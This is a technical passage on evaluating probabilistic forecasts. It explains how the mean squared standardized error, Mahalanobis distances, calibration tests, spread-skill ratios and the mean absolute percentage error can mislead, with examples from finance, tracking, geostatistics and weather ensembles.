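Principal components give another valid root, which Kessy and colleagues think is probably the most widely used. In the original units, its entries are the standardized sum and difference of the two errors, with squares of (0, 10). These squares locate the problem well, since the sum of the errors is zero and the difference is far too large. But the entries do not correspond to individual series, so it would be wrong to label them with the series' names.

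### The roots behind the published figures

In the control-chart paper, Triantafyllopoulos specifies the symmetric root of the covariance matrix, as in the metals study. Triantafyllopoulos and Harrison (2018) specify the same root in *Posterior mean and variance approximation for regression and time series problems*, and also ask that the entries of the standardized error be uncorrelated with each other. In the volatility paper, Triantafyllopoulos allows either a Cholesky root or a symmetric one.

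The choice of root affects how to read the preferred model's value of 1.37 for copper. With a symmetric root, the value is a mixture of all four metals' errors in which copper probably has the largest weight. With a Cholesky root, it describes copper given aluminium, or copper given lead and zinc, depending on which matrix the software factors. It does not describe copper alone in either case. The four metals' values sum to 4.70 whichever root is used, so the average squared distance was about 18% above its target of 4.

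### Testing the sum

If the model is right and the errors are normal, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom. For two series, it then exceeds 10 with a probability of $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. An error of at least one standard deviation in a single series has a probability of 32%.

The average distance over $N$ periods has mean $p$ and variance $2p/N$. For four series and 210 days, about 95% of averages should fall between 3.6 and 4.4. This single test replaces four, so it avoids the problem that one of several entries may fall outside its band by chance.

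Some methods use only this distance. Braun, Berta and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction*, build forecast regions for several outcomes at once. They standardize each error vector with a symmetric root and keep only its length. The region contains all outcomes whose standardized error has a length below a cutoff set on separate data. The regions are ellipsoids, and any other root would give the same regions.

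*Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the power of a test based on the sum of squared standardized errors against a shift in the mean depends only on the shift's squared Mahalanobis length. The test therefore gains no power when the whole shift falls on one standardized entry, whereas a test based on the largest entries can be much more powerful in that case.

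Estimating the covariance matrix also changes the results, and it affects the Cholesky entries unequally. Each later entry involves more estimated coefficients, so its distribution has heavier tails. Suppose the analyst replaces $Q$ with an estimate, the average of $ee'$ over $n$ earlier, independent error vectors with mean zero. Pournaderi's formulas then imply the following expected squares for four series, even though the model is right.

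| Earlier error vectors | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.40 | 1.58 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

With a short record, the last series in the order would look badly forecast only because of its position. Pournaderi corrects for this by using the appropriate Student t distribution to convert each entry to a normal score. For the sum, the exact reference distribution is Hotelling's, which replaces the chi-square when the covariance is estimated.

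### Calibration tests and the order of the series

Econometricians met the same problem in tests of whole forecast distributions. A common method, the Rosenblatt transform, puts the series in some order and finds each outcome's percentile in its forecast distribution, given the outcomes of the series before it in that order. If the model is right, these percentiles are independent and uniform. For normal forecasts, they are the Cholesky entries converted to percentiles, so they also depend on the order.

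Dovern and Manner (2020), in *Order-invariant tests for proper calibration of multivariate density forecasts*, measured how much a researcher could exploit this by choosing the order of the series. They simulated forecasts from a correct model and applied three established tests at the 5% level, always picking the order with the largest test statistic. The rejection rate rose to about 10% with two series and to more than 50% with six. They also tested forecasts of weekly returns on five national stock indices, which can be ordered in 120 ways. For one model and period, the p-value of one established test ranged from 0.005 to 0.999 depending on the order.

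In *Order invariance of the generalized Rosenblatt transform on standard Borel spaces*, Covington and Miller (2026) show that if each series depends directly only on certain parent series, every order that puts parents before their dependants gives the same percentiles. They also prove that any fixed order preserves all the information in the data, but the analyst has to choose the order before seeing the data. In their simplest example, a researcher with a single variable can count its percentile from the bottom or the top, and choosing whichever is smaller after seeing the data doubles the rate of false alarms.

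Dovern and Manner's own tests avoid the choice of a matrix square root. One uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't depend on the order of the series when the forecasts are normal. Another standardizes each series' error conditional on all the other series and adds up the squares. In the example these squares are (9, 9), because each error is three conditional standard deviations from the value the other implies. A third adds up the squares for each series conditional on every possible subset of the others, which gives 80 terms for five series.

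The squared standardized error of each series given all the others is worth using more often as a descriptive figure. It has a target of one and a clear meaning for its series, and it does not depend on the order of the series or their units. But these squared errors are correlated with one another, so they do not add up to the Mahalanobis distance, and their sum does not have a chi-square distribution. Dovern and Manner derive the distribution of the sum for normal forecasts and simulate it for others.

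Which test detects a faulty model more often depends on the fault. In one set of simulations with six series and 50 forecasts, the correlations were 0.5 in the model but actually 0.4. The test that conditions each series on all the others rejected the model 37% of the time, compared with 25% for the Mahalanobis distance. When the true standard deviations were instead 10% larger than the model's, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better, rejecting the model 48% of the time compared with 43%.

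Pournaderi keeps the ordered percentiles but averages the evidence over many random orders. Compared with using a single random order, this raised the probability of detecting a shift in a few series by 0.03 to 0.06, and of detecting some widespread shifts by up to 0.17. The gain is modest and takes a lot of extra computation, but averaging also removes the temptation to pick an order.

### What to report

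Recent work on multivariate calibration also favours several simple summaries over a single one. *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization* (2025) and *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (2026) check calibration using chosen functions that reduce the outcome to one number, such as the value of one series, the average across series or a measure of their dependence. Each function tests a different aspect of the forecast.

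For the MSSE, the natural pair is the average squared Mahalanobis distance, with its target of $p$, and the separately standardized figure for each series,

$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{e_{it}^2}{Q_{ii,t}},$$

with its target of one. Suppose the model in the example has the right variances but the true correlation is 0.5 instead of 0.8. The separate figures then average (1, 1), and the distance averages 3.33 instead of 2. Together they show that the variances are fine and the stated correlation is not. The Cholesky entries alone would average (1, 2.33), which looks like a problem with the second series.

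The pair cannot detect a missed correlation if the model sets every correlation to zero. The distance is then the sum of the separate squares, so its average adds nothing to theirs. Triantafyllopoulos and Harrison also check that the average product of two different entries of $u_t$ is close to zero, which covers this case.

Authors who also publish the entries of a full standardization should say which matrix square root they used. For a Cholesky root, they should give the order of the series and say whether they factored the covariance matrix or its inverse. For a symmetric root of the covariance matrix, they should give the units of each series.

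## What a value near one shows and what it leaves out

It is tempting to read an MSSE near one as proof that a model forecasts well. That conclusion takes three steps:

1. The observed MSSE is near one, so its expected value is one.
2. Its expected value is one, so the stated uncertainty fits the errors in every period.
3. The stated uncertainty fits the errors, so the errors are small.

The observed value is a more reliable guide to the expected value when the record is longer. With 210 forecasts and normal errors, if the true error variances are 10% larger than the model's forecast variances, the mean squared standardized error still falls within the 95% band for a correct model about four times in five. More data fixes this problem, but the other two steps can fail however long the record is.

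### Correct uncertainty, large errors

Take a stationary series, meaning one whose mean, variance and correlations do not change over time:

$$y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1}+\epsilon_t,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\epsilon_t)=1.$$

A series follows $y_t=0.9\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, where the noise $\varepsilon_t$ is independent over time with mean 0 and variance 1. The series has a long-run mean of 0 and a long-run variance of $1/(1-0.81)\approx5.26$. One forecaster predicts $0.9\,y_{t-1}$ and states a variance of 1. Another always predicts 0 and states a variance of 5.26. Both have an expected MSSE of one, because each forecaster's expected squared error equals the stated variance, but the second's mean squared error is more than five times as large.

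Any forecaster who uses only part of the available information should still have an MSSE near one if they state the right variance given that part. The MSSE shows whether the stated variances match the squared errors on average, but not whether the forecaster could have reduced the uncertainty by using more information.

In this example, checking the correlation between successive errors identifies the uninformative forecaster, whose errors have a correlation of 0.9. This check does not always work. The climatological forecaster in Gneiting and colleagues' simulation had uncorrelated errors because the information that would have improved its forecasts was not in the past outcomes. In such cases, one needs a better forecaster for comparison, and either a measure of accuracy or a score that also penalizes wide forecasts.

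### The IBM and S&P 500 returns

The share-price study by Triantafyllopoulos also shows, with real data, that the MSSE can change while the point forecasts stay the same. In the one-lag run, lowering $\beta$ reduced the MSSE from (2.41, 2.05) to (0.98, 0.95), while the mean absolute error stayed at (7.38, 6.37). The point forecasts did not change because the uncertainty about the coefficients is proportional to the noise covariance, so the noise covariance cancels out of the multiplier that updates the coefficients.

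The paper describes the returns as daily, but average errors of 6 to 7 would be very large for daily returns in per cent and more plausible for monthly ones. The comparison does not depend on whether the returns are daily or monthly.

The number of lags does affect the point forecasts. These are the results for $\delta=0.98$ and $\beta=0.9$, with IBM first in each pair:

| Lags | MSSE | Mean absolute error |
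|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.979, 0.949 | 7.375, 6.365 |
| 2 | 0.991, 0.975 | 9.061, 7.002 |
| 3 | 0.859, 0.866 | 8.280, 6.369 |
| 5 | 0.841, 0.843 | 8.117, 6.236 |
| 10 | 0.824, 0.826 | 7.704, 5.886 |
| 50 | 0.814, 0.796 | 7.009, 5.733 |

The two-lag model that Triantafyllopoulos chose has the MSSE closest to one and the largest errors on both series. The 50-lag model has the smallest errors and the MSSE furthest from one. Part of the difference may arise because the 50-lag model begins forecasting 48 periods later and so avoids some early forecasts made with poorly estimated coefficients.

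Triantafyllopoulos also used the two-lag model to forecast further ahead, and those forecasts are a much more extreme example. The mean error in the last column keeps the signs of the errors.

| Steps ahead | MSSE | Mean absolute error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991, 0.975 | 9.06, 7.00 | 0.22, 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.949, 0.962 | 11.5, 9.8 | 0.21, 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.128, 1.084 | 20.9, 20.6 | 2.7, 7.3 |
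| 5 | 1.360, 1.481 | 260, 369 | 171, 295 |
| 10 | 2.034, 1.826 | 1.8 million, 2.8 million | 1.6 million, 2.7 million |
| 20 | 2.785, 2.919 | 1.24 × 10¹⁴, 2.00 × 10¹⁴ | 1.24 × 10¹⁴, 1.99 × 10¹⁴ |

Between 1 and 20 steps, the mean absolute error grows more than ten-trillion-fold while the MSSE does not even triple. The formula for the stated covariance explains why. At $h$ steps ahead, it is proportional to

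$$\hat F_{t+h}'\,R_t(h)\,\hat F_{t+h}+1,$$

where $R_t(h)$ is the uncertainty about the coefficients and $\hat F_{t+h}$ contains the lagged values. The model has not observed most of these values yet, so it uses its own forecasts of them. If those forecasts explode, the stated standard deviation explodes in proportion. An error of $10^{14}$ is then unremarkable by the model's own standards.

At 20 steps, the mean error is also about 99% of the mean absolute error, so almost all of the total absolute error came from errors in the same direction. The corresponding figures at one step are 2% and 5%.

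Triantafyllopoulos calls the MSSE reasonable at every horizon and considers the model usable up to five steps ahead. That is hard to accept, since the errors at five steps are 29 and 53 times as large as at one step. Always forecasting a return of zero would work about as well at five steps as at one.

### Faults that cancel in the average

Even when the expected MSSE is one, the forecast variance can be wrong in every period, because variances that are too high in some periods can offset those that are too low in others. Suppose a model's forecast variance is always 5, while the true error variance is 1 in calm periods and 9 in turbulent ones, and each kind makes up half the record. The expected squared standardized errors are 0.2 and 1.8, which average to one. If the errors are normal, the model's 95% intervals almost never miss in calm periods but miss 14% of the time in turbulent ones.

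The remedy is to compute the MSSE separately for groups of periods that a forecaster could have told apart in advance, such as periods after large errors and periods after small ones. Another check is the average fourth power of the standardized errors, which should be 3 for normal errors but is 4.9 in this example.

*Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* gives a tracking example that uses the squared Mahalanobis distance. The true values of four noise settings were 1, 2, 0.2 and 0.1. A filter with settings of 0.855, 3, 0.122 and 0.294 had the same average squared distance as the correct filter, but a different variance. With normal errors and $p$ series, that variance should be $2p$, so one can check it as well as the mean.

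A single extreme error can also bring the MSSE close to one when the stated variances for all the other periods are too large. If 209 squared standardized errors average 0.5 and the remaining error is 10.3 standard deviations, the MSSE for the 210 periods is about one, even though the stated variances for those 209 periods were about twice as large as they should have been. The median of the squared standardized errors is a useful check because one extreme value hardly changes it.

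The MSSE can be near one even when the forecasts are biased, if the model also overstates the variance of the errors. If the forecasts are too low by 1 on average, the errors vary around that average with variance 3, and the model states a variance of 4, then the expected MSSE is $(3+1^2)/4=1$. Removing the bias would cut the mean squared error by a quarter but move the MSSE away from one, to 0.75. The bias can be detected from the average standardized error, which should be zero. In this example it is 0.5, and with 210 forecasts its standard deviation from chance is only 0.07.

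The MSSE is insensitive to small biases because a bias adds only its square to the total. *Tracing the Geographic Origin of the Pine Wilt Vector Monochamus alternatus* maps carbon isotopes to trace where beetles came from. Its model with the best root mean square standardized error, 0.91, had an average standardized error of −0.15, which the paper describes as a possible systematic underestimate. A bias of that size adds only about 0.02 to the mean square.

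A missed correlation between two series matters to anyone exposed to both. Suppose a model gives each series the correct variance of 1 but gives their correlation as 0 when it is 0.5. The expected MSSE is still (1, 1), but for someone who holds one unit of each, the model gives the total a variance of 2 when the true variance is 3. *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (2024) addresses this by averaging the whole matrix $u_tu_t'$ over time. The diagonal of the average is the MSSE, and the off-diagonal entries, which should be near zero, would average 0.5 here.

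Errors in one series can be correlated with later errors in another. Suppose each series' standardized errors are uncorrelated with their own past, but yesterday's error in the first series has a correlation of 0.6 with today's error in the second. The MSSE is still (1, 1), and checking each series only against its own past would miss this correlation. Yet using the first series' previous error to forecast the second would cut the second's error variance by 36%. The check therefore has to cover the correlation of every entry of $u_t$ with every entry of $u_{t-1}$, and preferably longer lags too.

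### Covariance estimates that absorb the model's mistakes

An estimated noise covariance makes these faults harder to see, because it grows when a badly specified model makes large errors. Triantafyllopoulos and Harrison simulated 1,000 pairs of series, each with one series that had a wandering level and one that had a seasonal pattern, and fitted a model that forces both to have the same structure. For the seasonal series, this model's mean squared error was 201, against 7.9 for the correct model, but its MSSE was only 2.83. After 500 observations, its estimate of that series' noise variance averaged 77, while the true value was 5.

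When both series had wandering levels, the same restrictive model had MSSEs of 1.009 and 1.075, close to the ideal value of one. However, its mean squared errors were about 9% higher than those of the correct model, and after 500 observations it estimated a noise covariance of 2 as 1.1 and a noise variance of 5 as 3.3. The MSSE depends on the total forecast covariance, so it doesn't separate uncertainty in the hidden state from noise, and overestimating one can offset underestimating the other.

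### Decisions that depend on the stated uncertainty

Measures of point error, such as the MAPE, would not change if a model's stated variances were ten times too small, but many decisions would suffer. If a single series has normal errors and an MSSE of 2.41, the higher of the two values in the first share-price run above, its true standard deviation is 1.55 times the stated one. A nominal 95% interval then contains the outcome only 79% of the time. A trading desk that sizes its positions to keep the stated risk at a limit would carry 55% more risk than the limit allows.

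Alarms are even more sensitive. An alarm set at three stated standard deviations should go off by chance about once in 370 periods, but here it would go off once in 19. Overstated uncertainty can make an alarm miss large jumps. With an MSSE of 0.044, the first entry in another share-price run, a jump five times the typical error would reach only about one stated standard deviation, so the alarm would not go off.

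Not every use of $Q_t$ depends on its overall scale. In the same paper, Triantafyllopoulos divided money among eight currencies by choosing the weights $a_t$ with the smallest stated variance for a given expected return $m$. Without further constraints, this gives

$$a_t=\frac{m\,Q_t^{-1}f_t}{f_t'Q_t^{-1}f_t}.$$

Multiplying $Q_t$ by a constant changes only the stated risk of the portfolio. The constant cancels in the weights, which depend on the relative sizes of the variances and on the correlations. For choosing the weights, the off-diagonal check therefore matters at least as much as the MSSE.

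The returns are weak evidence for the model's covariances. When the weights also had to sum to one, the best version had a mean cumulative return of 36.9%, while equal weights lost 8.6%. But increasing the lags from 10 to 15 turned the gain into a loss of 20.6%. These versions also differed in their point forecasts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stated uncertainty.

### Target tracking

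Tracking engineers use the squared Mahalanobis distance, or normalized innovation squared, to decide whether to trust a filter's stated uncertainty. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) divides the average of this distance by the number of measured quantities, so the target is one, as for the MSSE. According to the paper, a value above one is a sign of either overconfidence or significant bias, so the value alone cannot show which is present.

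The filter can also be wrong about the hidden state while its measurement forecasts look acceptable. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) simulates tracking drones with 5G radio signals. Because the simulation supplies the drone's true position and speed, the study could compare the normalized innovation squared, which has a target of 3, with the corresponding figure for the state, which has a target of 4. The two figures missed their targets in opposite directions, and no single choice of measurement noise made the filter consistent. The study attributes the remaining overconfidence to a correlation between axes that the filter ignores and to occasional very large errors in the measured direction. It advises against using such a filter's uncertainty to screen measurements or to combine them with other sources.

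Rejecting outlying measurements lowers the average, so it can also hide overconfidence completely. Suppose a filter's stated variance is half the true variance of a normally distributed error, and the filter rejects every error beyond two stated standard deviations. The mean squared standardized error of the remaining measurements is 1.01. The problem is still visible in the rejection rate, which is 16% instead of the expected 5%.

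### Spatial interpolation

Geostatisticians use standardized errors to check maps. Kriging, their standard method, predicts the value at an unsampled place as a weighted average of nearby observations and also gives a variance for the prediction. To test it, they usually leave out each observation in turn, predict it from the rest, and divide the error by the stated standard deviation. They often report the root mean square of these ratios as the RMSSE, an abbreviation that in forecasting means the root mean squared *scaled* error. The target for the geostatistical RMSSE is also one, but only its square is comparable with an MSSE.

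Some mapping studies instead use the median of the squared standardized errors. Half of all standard normal values lie within 0.674 of zero, so the median square should be $0.674^2\approx0.455$. In *Zinc deficiency is highly prevalent and spatially dependent over short distances*, Belay, Gashu and colleagues (2021) used this median to test a map of zinc levels in the blood of Ethiopian women. They obtained 0.414, which is within the 95% range for a valid model, 0.355 to 0.575.

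The median is robust to outliers, but its target depends on the shape of the error distribution. If the errors follow a Student t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom and the model's forecast variance is correct, the target is 0.384 for the median and still one for the mean.

The zinc map is also a real example of predictions that give little information even though their stated uncertainty is correct. Zinc levels were correlated only up to distances of about 45 km, and most of the country had few observations that close together. Where observations are sparse, the prediction tends towards the overall mean and the stated variance is large, as with the forecaster who always states the long-run mean and variance. Belay and colleagues show where this happens with a map of the prediction variance, and they recommend more local sampling where it is high.

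*Integrated biophysical assessment and erosion hotspot mapping for land degradation prioritization* reports values between 0.97 and 1.17 for six soil properties as "confirming unbiased predictions". These values can't confirm that, because a larger bias can be offset by a smaller variance, and the accompanying table gives no mean errors. *A GIS-based multi-criteria framework for mapping potential irrigated agricultural zones* does report mean errors, but interprets a value of 1.346 for gravel content as a possible overestimate of variability. A value above one suggests an underestimate, since the squared errors were on average about 1.8 times as large as the stated variances implied.

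*Spatial epidemiology of lumpy skin disease outbreaks in Thailand* correctly interprets its value of 1.25 as a sign of underestimated uncertainty. Multiplying every stated standard deviation by 1.25 would bring the value to one, but the correlation between predicted and observed case numbers would still be only 0.38.

### Weather ensembles

Weather services express uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions or use slightly different models. The variance between the members serves as the stated variance, and the average of the members as the point forecast. The usual check is the spread–skill ratio, also called the spread–error ratio:

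$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{average ensemble variance}}{\text{mean squared error of the ensemble mean}}}.$$

For an ensemble of $M$ members, *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) subtracts $1/M$ of the average variance from the squared error, to allow for the chance error in a mean of only $M$ values. Its ratio divides variance by squared error, the reverse of the MSSE, so the target is still one but a value below one means overconfidence. The paper averages the variances and squared errors before dividing, so the ratio doesn't measure how well they match from day to day.

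Machine-learning weather models now often have a ratio of ensemble spread to forecast error close to one. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) averaged 0.99 in both of its test years. It also reports that its ensemble mean was more accurate than that of the leading European ensemble for five main variables, which could not be inferred from the ratio. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) came within 4% of one for every variable from the third day onwards. However, *HRRRCast* (2025), a regional model, averaged only 0.6, which corresponds to squared errors 2.8 times the ensemble variance.

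Averages over forecast horizons can hide faults, as averages over time can. The ratio for *FourCastNet 3* (2025) was near one overall, but the ensemble was too wide at first and too narrow between 24 and 200 hours. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the ratios for five of six variables averaged 0.96 to 0.97 over days 1 to 10, but at the starting time, before any forecasting, the ratios for all six ranged from 0.43 to 0.68.

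A ratio of spread to error near one at individual places can also miss correlation between them. In *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026) made ensembles from existing single-forecast models by adding small random changes to the models' weights. For three of the models, the ratios ten days ahead were 1.08, 1.11 and 0.94 at individual grid points, but 3.2, 2.5 and 1.6 for the average over the whole map. A ratio of 3.2 means that the ensemble variance of the average was about ten times its squared error. Each member uses one set of altered weights throughout, so its whole map tends to drift in the same direction. These drifts do not cancel in the spatial average, while local errors partly do.

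A harmful correction can even produce a ratio of one. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, examine an ensemble whose members vary too much around the long-run mean. Over the whole record, the outcomes have a variance of 1 and each member has a variance of 4. The correlation is 0.9 both between any two members and between each member and the outcome. For a large ensemble, these values imply the first row below. The other rows show two ways to bring the ratio to one.

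| Ensemble | Average ensemble variance | Mean squared error | Spread–skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Random noise added to each member | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Every member's distance from the long-run mean halved | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Judging by the original ratio, the ensemble seems too narrow, so a forecaster might widen it by adding noise. This makes the ratio perfect but leaves the mean squared error at 1.0. Halving the swings also makes the ratio perfect, but it narrows the ensemble further and cuts the error to a tenth. Another standard check, counting how often the outcome falls at each rank among the sorted members, doesn't distinguish the two corrections either, because the counts are even in both cases.

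The correlation between the errors and the forecasts distinguishes the added noise from the halved swings. If a model is right, its errors are uncorrelated with everything known when it makes the forecast, including the forecast itself. The correlation is zero with the halved swings but −0.95 with the added noise, because high forecasts are then consistently too high and low ones too low.

Dirkson and Buehner found a similar cancellation in Canada's operational ensemble. Its five-day summer temperature forecasts varied too much over part of the southeastern United States, but a version of the spread–error check that removes average bias showed no problem. Even after this correction, the ensemble gave too high a probability to the hottest 5% of temperatures. They recommend comparing the long-run mean and variance of the forecasts with those of the outcomes, and comparing how strongly the members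 correlate with each other and with the outcome.

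## The absolute percentage error and the forecasts it favours

Forecasts with very large errors can have an MSSE near one, so it helps to publish it together with a measure of the errors' size. Triantafyllopoulos uses the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which for $p$ series and $N$ one-step forecasts is the vector

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\begin{pmatrix}|e_{1t}|/y_{1t}\\ \vdots\\ |e_{pt}|/y_{pt}\end{pmatrix}.$$

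Multiplying by 100 turns the fractions into percentages. Each entry uses the errors of only one series, so it does not require choosing a matrix square root or depend on the order of the series.

The absolute percentage error is popular because it is easy to explain. A manager who has never heard of a variance can understand that forecasts missed by 5% on average. The units also cancel, so managers can compare errors in boxes sold with errors in dollars of revenue. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (West, 2020) calls it "simply key in commercial applications". *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) collects four surveys of businesses and organizations, in which the share of respondents who used it was 9% in 1982, 52% in 1995, and about 45% in 2006 and 2007. In the 2008 volumes of two forecasting journals, 13 of the 57 papers that scored forecasts used percentage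 errors, compared with 2 of 109 in four meteorology journals.

### The forecast with the lowest expected percentage error

Suppose a forecaster knows the distribution of the next value, with density $p(y)$ on the positive numbers, and has to name a single number $f$. The expected percentage error is

$$E\,\frac{|y-f|}{y}=\int_0^f\frac{f-y}{y}\,p(y)\,dy+\int_f^\infty\frac{y-f}{y}\,p(y)\,dy.$$

Raising $f$ slightly increases the percentage error for every outcome below $f$ and reduces it for every outcome above, in both cases at the rate $1/y$. The derivative is therefore

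$$\int_0^f\frac{p(y)}{y}\,dy-\int_f^\infty\frac{p(y)}{y}\,dy,$$

which is zero when $f$ splits the area under $p(y)/y$ in half. The best forecast is thus the median of a distribution with density proportional to $p(y)/y$. This distribution gives more weight to small outcomes than the true one does, so its median is lower than the true median.

Gneiting proves more generally that multiplying an error measure by a weight $w(y)$ that depends only on the outcome $y$ has the same effect on the best forecast as replacing the density $p(y)$ with one proportional to $w(y)p(y)$. The MAPE is the case where the measure is the absolute error and the weight is $1/y$.

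Suppose the outcome is 50 or 150 with equal probability. Dividing the probabilities by the outcomes gives weights in the ratio $\tfrac1{50}:\tfrac1{150}$, or 3 to 1, so the reweighted distribution puts 75% on 50, which is therefore its median. A forecast of 50 is exactly right half the time and off by 100/150 otherwise, for an expected error of 33%. A forecast of 100, the mean, is always off by 50, which is 100% of the lower outcome and 33% of the higher, or 67% on average. A forecaster who wants a low MAPE would therefore always forecast 50, the lower outcome.

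### How far the best forecast falls below the mean

Prices and sales often have roughly lognormal distributions, which means that the logarithm $x=\log y$ is normal, with some mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Dividing the density by $y$ multiplies the normal density of $x$ by $e^{-x}$, and completing the square gives

$$e^{-x}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\mu+\sigma^2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

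This is another normal density with the same variance and a mean lower by $\sigma^2$. The best forecast under the MAPE is therefore $\exp(\mu-\sigma^2)$, which is also the mode of $y$, as West notes. The median is $\exp(\mu)$ and the mean is $\exp(\mu+\sigma^2/2)$. The table gives the expected percentage error of each forecast for two values of $\sigma$, with $\mu=0$.

| Forecast | Value, σ = 0.5 | Expected error | Value, σ = 0.015 | Expected error |
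|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under MAPE | 0.78 | 38% | 0.9998 | 1.20% |
| Median | 1 | 43% | 1 | 1.20% |
| Mean | 1.13 | 50% | 1.0001 | 1.20% |

With $\sigma=0.5$, which is plausible for the weekly sales of a single product, the forecast that minimizes the expected absolute percentage error is 31% below the mean. A shop that ordered this quantity each week would order far less than its customers want on average. With $\sigma=0.015$, a reasonable figure for one day's movement in a metal price, the gap is 0.03%. The bias towards low forecasts is then too small to explain a clear difference between two models' MAPEs on daily prices.

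The best forecast under the MAPE falls further below the mean as the forecast horizon grows. If the logarithm of a price follows a random walk with a daily standard deviation of 0.015, its standard deviation over 250 trading days is 0.24, and the best forecast is 8% below the mean.

The lowest expected percentage error for a lognormal variable is $2\Phi(\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For small $\sigma$ this is about $0.8\,\sigma$, so the MAPE is roughly proportional to the volatility even when the distribution is known exactly. A lower MAPE for aluminium than for copper may therefore only mean that the aluminium series is less volatile.

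### A simulation in which the pessimist wins

Gneiting uses a simulation to show how misleading the absolute percentage error can be when outcomes are close to zero. The simulation generates 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. Each value is the square of a normal variable with mean zero, whose variance $\sigma_t^2$ changes from day to day and averages 1. A "statistician" knows the variance and forecasts the true conditional mean, $\sigma_t^2$. An "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05.

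| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | MAPE, as a multiple of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 |

The pessimist, who ignores all the data, has by far the lowest MAPE. The scores are enormous because a squared normal variable is often very close to zero, and in this example the expected percentage error of any fixed positive forecast is infinite. The best strategy is to forecast a value close to zero. A forecast of $10^{-10}$ every day had a MAPE of 1.00, or 100%.

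The pessimist also narrowly beats the statistician on mean absolute error, but for a different reason. The statistician forecast the mean, whereas the expected absolute error is lowest for a forecast of the median, which here is only $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who forecast the median had a mean absolute error of 0.86, well below the pessimist's.

Strictly speaking, the expected percentage error is also infinite for a dynamic linear model with normal forecasts, because the normal distribution has positive density around zero, where $1/|y|$ has an infinite integral. For a price 50 standard deviations above zero, this would never show up in recorded errors. The problem is more serious for a model of log prices whose noise variance has to be estimated. The forecast for the logarithm is then a Student t distribution, whose tails are so heavy that $p(y)/y$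 again has an infinite integral. West calls these cases practically important and suggests truncating the distribution at finite limits.

### Forecasting too high and too low

If forecasts are not negative, a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, but one that is too high can miss by any percentage. A forecast of 500 for an outcome of 100, for example, has an error of 400%. Always forecasting zero gives a MAPE of 100%, so a higher MAPE is worse than forecasting zero every time.

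In Hyndsight's *Errors on percentage errors*, the statistician Rob Hyndman credits Armstrong with first pointing out this asymmetry, in 1985. Makridakis later illustrated it with a forecast of 100 for an outcome of 150, which has an error of 33%, and a forecast of 150 for an outcome of 100, which has an error of 50%. Goodwin and Lawton replied in 1999 that the MAPE is symmetric on a percentage scale, since forecasts of 90 and 110 both miss an outcome of 100 by 10%.

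Both sides' examples are correct. Goodwin and Lawton hold the outcome fixed and vary the forecast. But a forecaster has to choose the forecast before the outcome is known, and with the forecast fixed at 100, outcomes of 50 and 150 give errors of 100% and 33%. Low forecasts are attractive because, for a given forecast, an outcome below it gives a larger percentage error than an outcome the same distance above it.

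The sign convention has caused further confusion. With $e_t=y_t-f_t$, a forecast that is too high has a negative error, so the heavier penalty falls on negative errors. Hyndman admits that his 2006 paper with Koehler, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, reversed this. Bao, Xiong and Hu (2013) repeated the mistake in *Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Prediction using Multiple-Output Support Vector Regression*, citing the 2006 paper.

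Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the outcome favours high forecasts instead of low ones. The best forecast is then the median of a density proportional to $y\,p(y)$, which for the lognormal variable with $\sigma=0.5$ is 1.28, higher than the mean. In Gneiting's simulation, the optimist had the lowest score of the three on this measure. Squaring the original percentage errors strengthens their bias towards low forecasts, reducing the best lognormal forecast from 0.78 to 0.69.

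### Outcomes at or near zero

If any outcome is zero, the MAPE is infinite, or undefined if the forecast for that outcome was also zero. Hyndman and Koehler show that ordinary data can contain exact zeros, as in monthly returns on Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant.

Small outcomes can distort the MAPE almost as much. Suppose forecasts for 100 months miss by 5% on average, and in another month the forecast is 10 units but only 1 is sold. The error for that month is 900%, which raises the MAPE for all 101 months to nearly 14%. A ranking of two models on this record would depend mostly on that one month.

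West describes a fix for sales data, the zero-adjusted absolute percentage error. It equals the usual percentage error when the outcome is positive and a separate penalty that depends on the forecast when the outcome is zero. The simplest penalty is the forecast itself, so forecasting 1 when nothing sells gives the same error as forecasting 0 when one unit sells.

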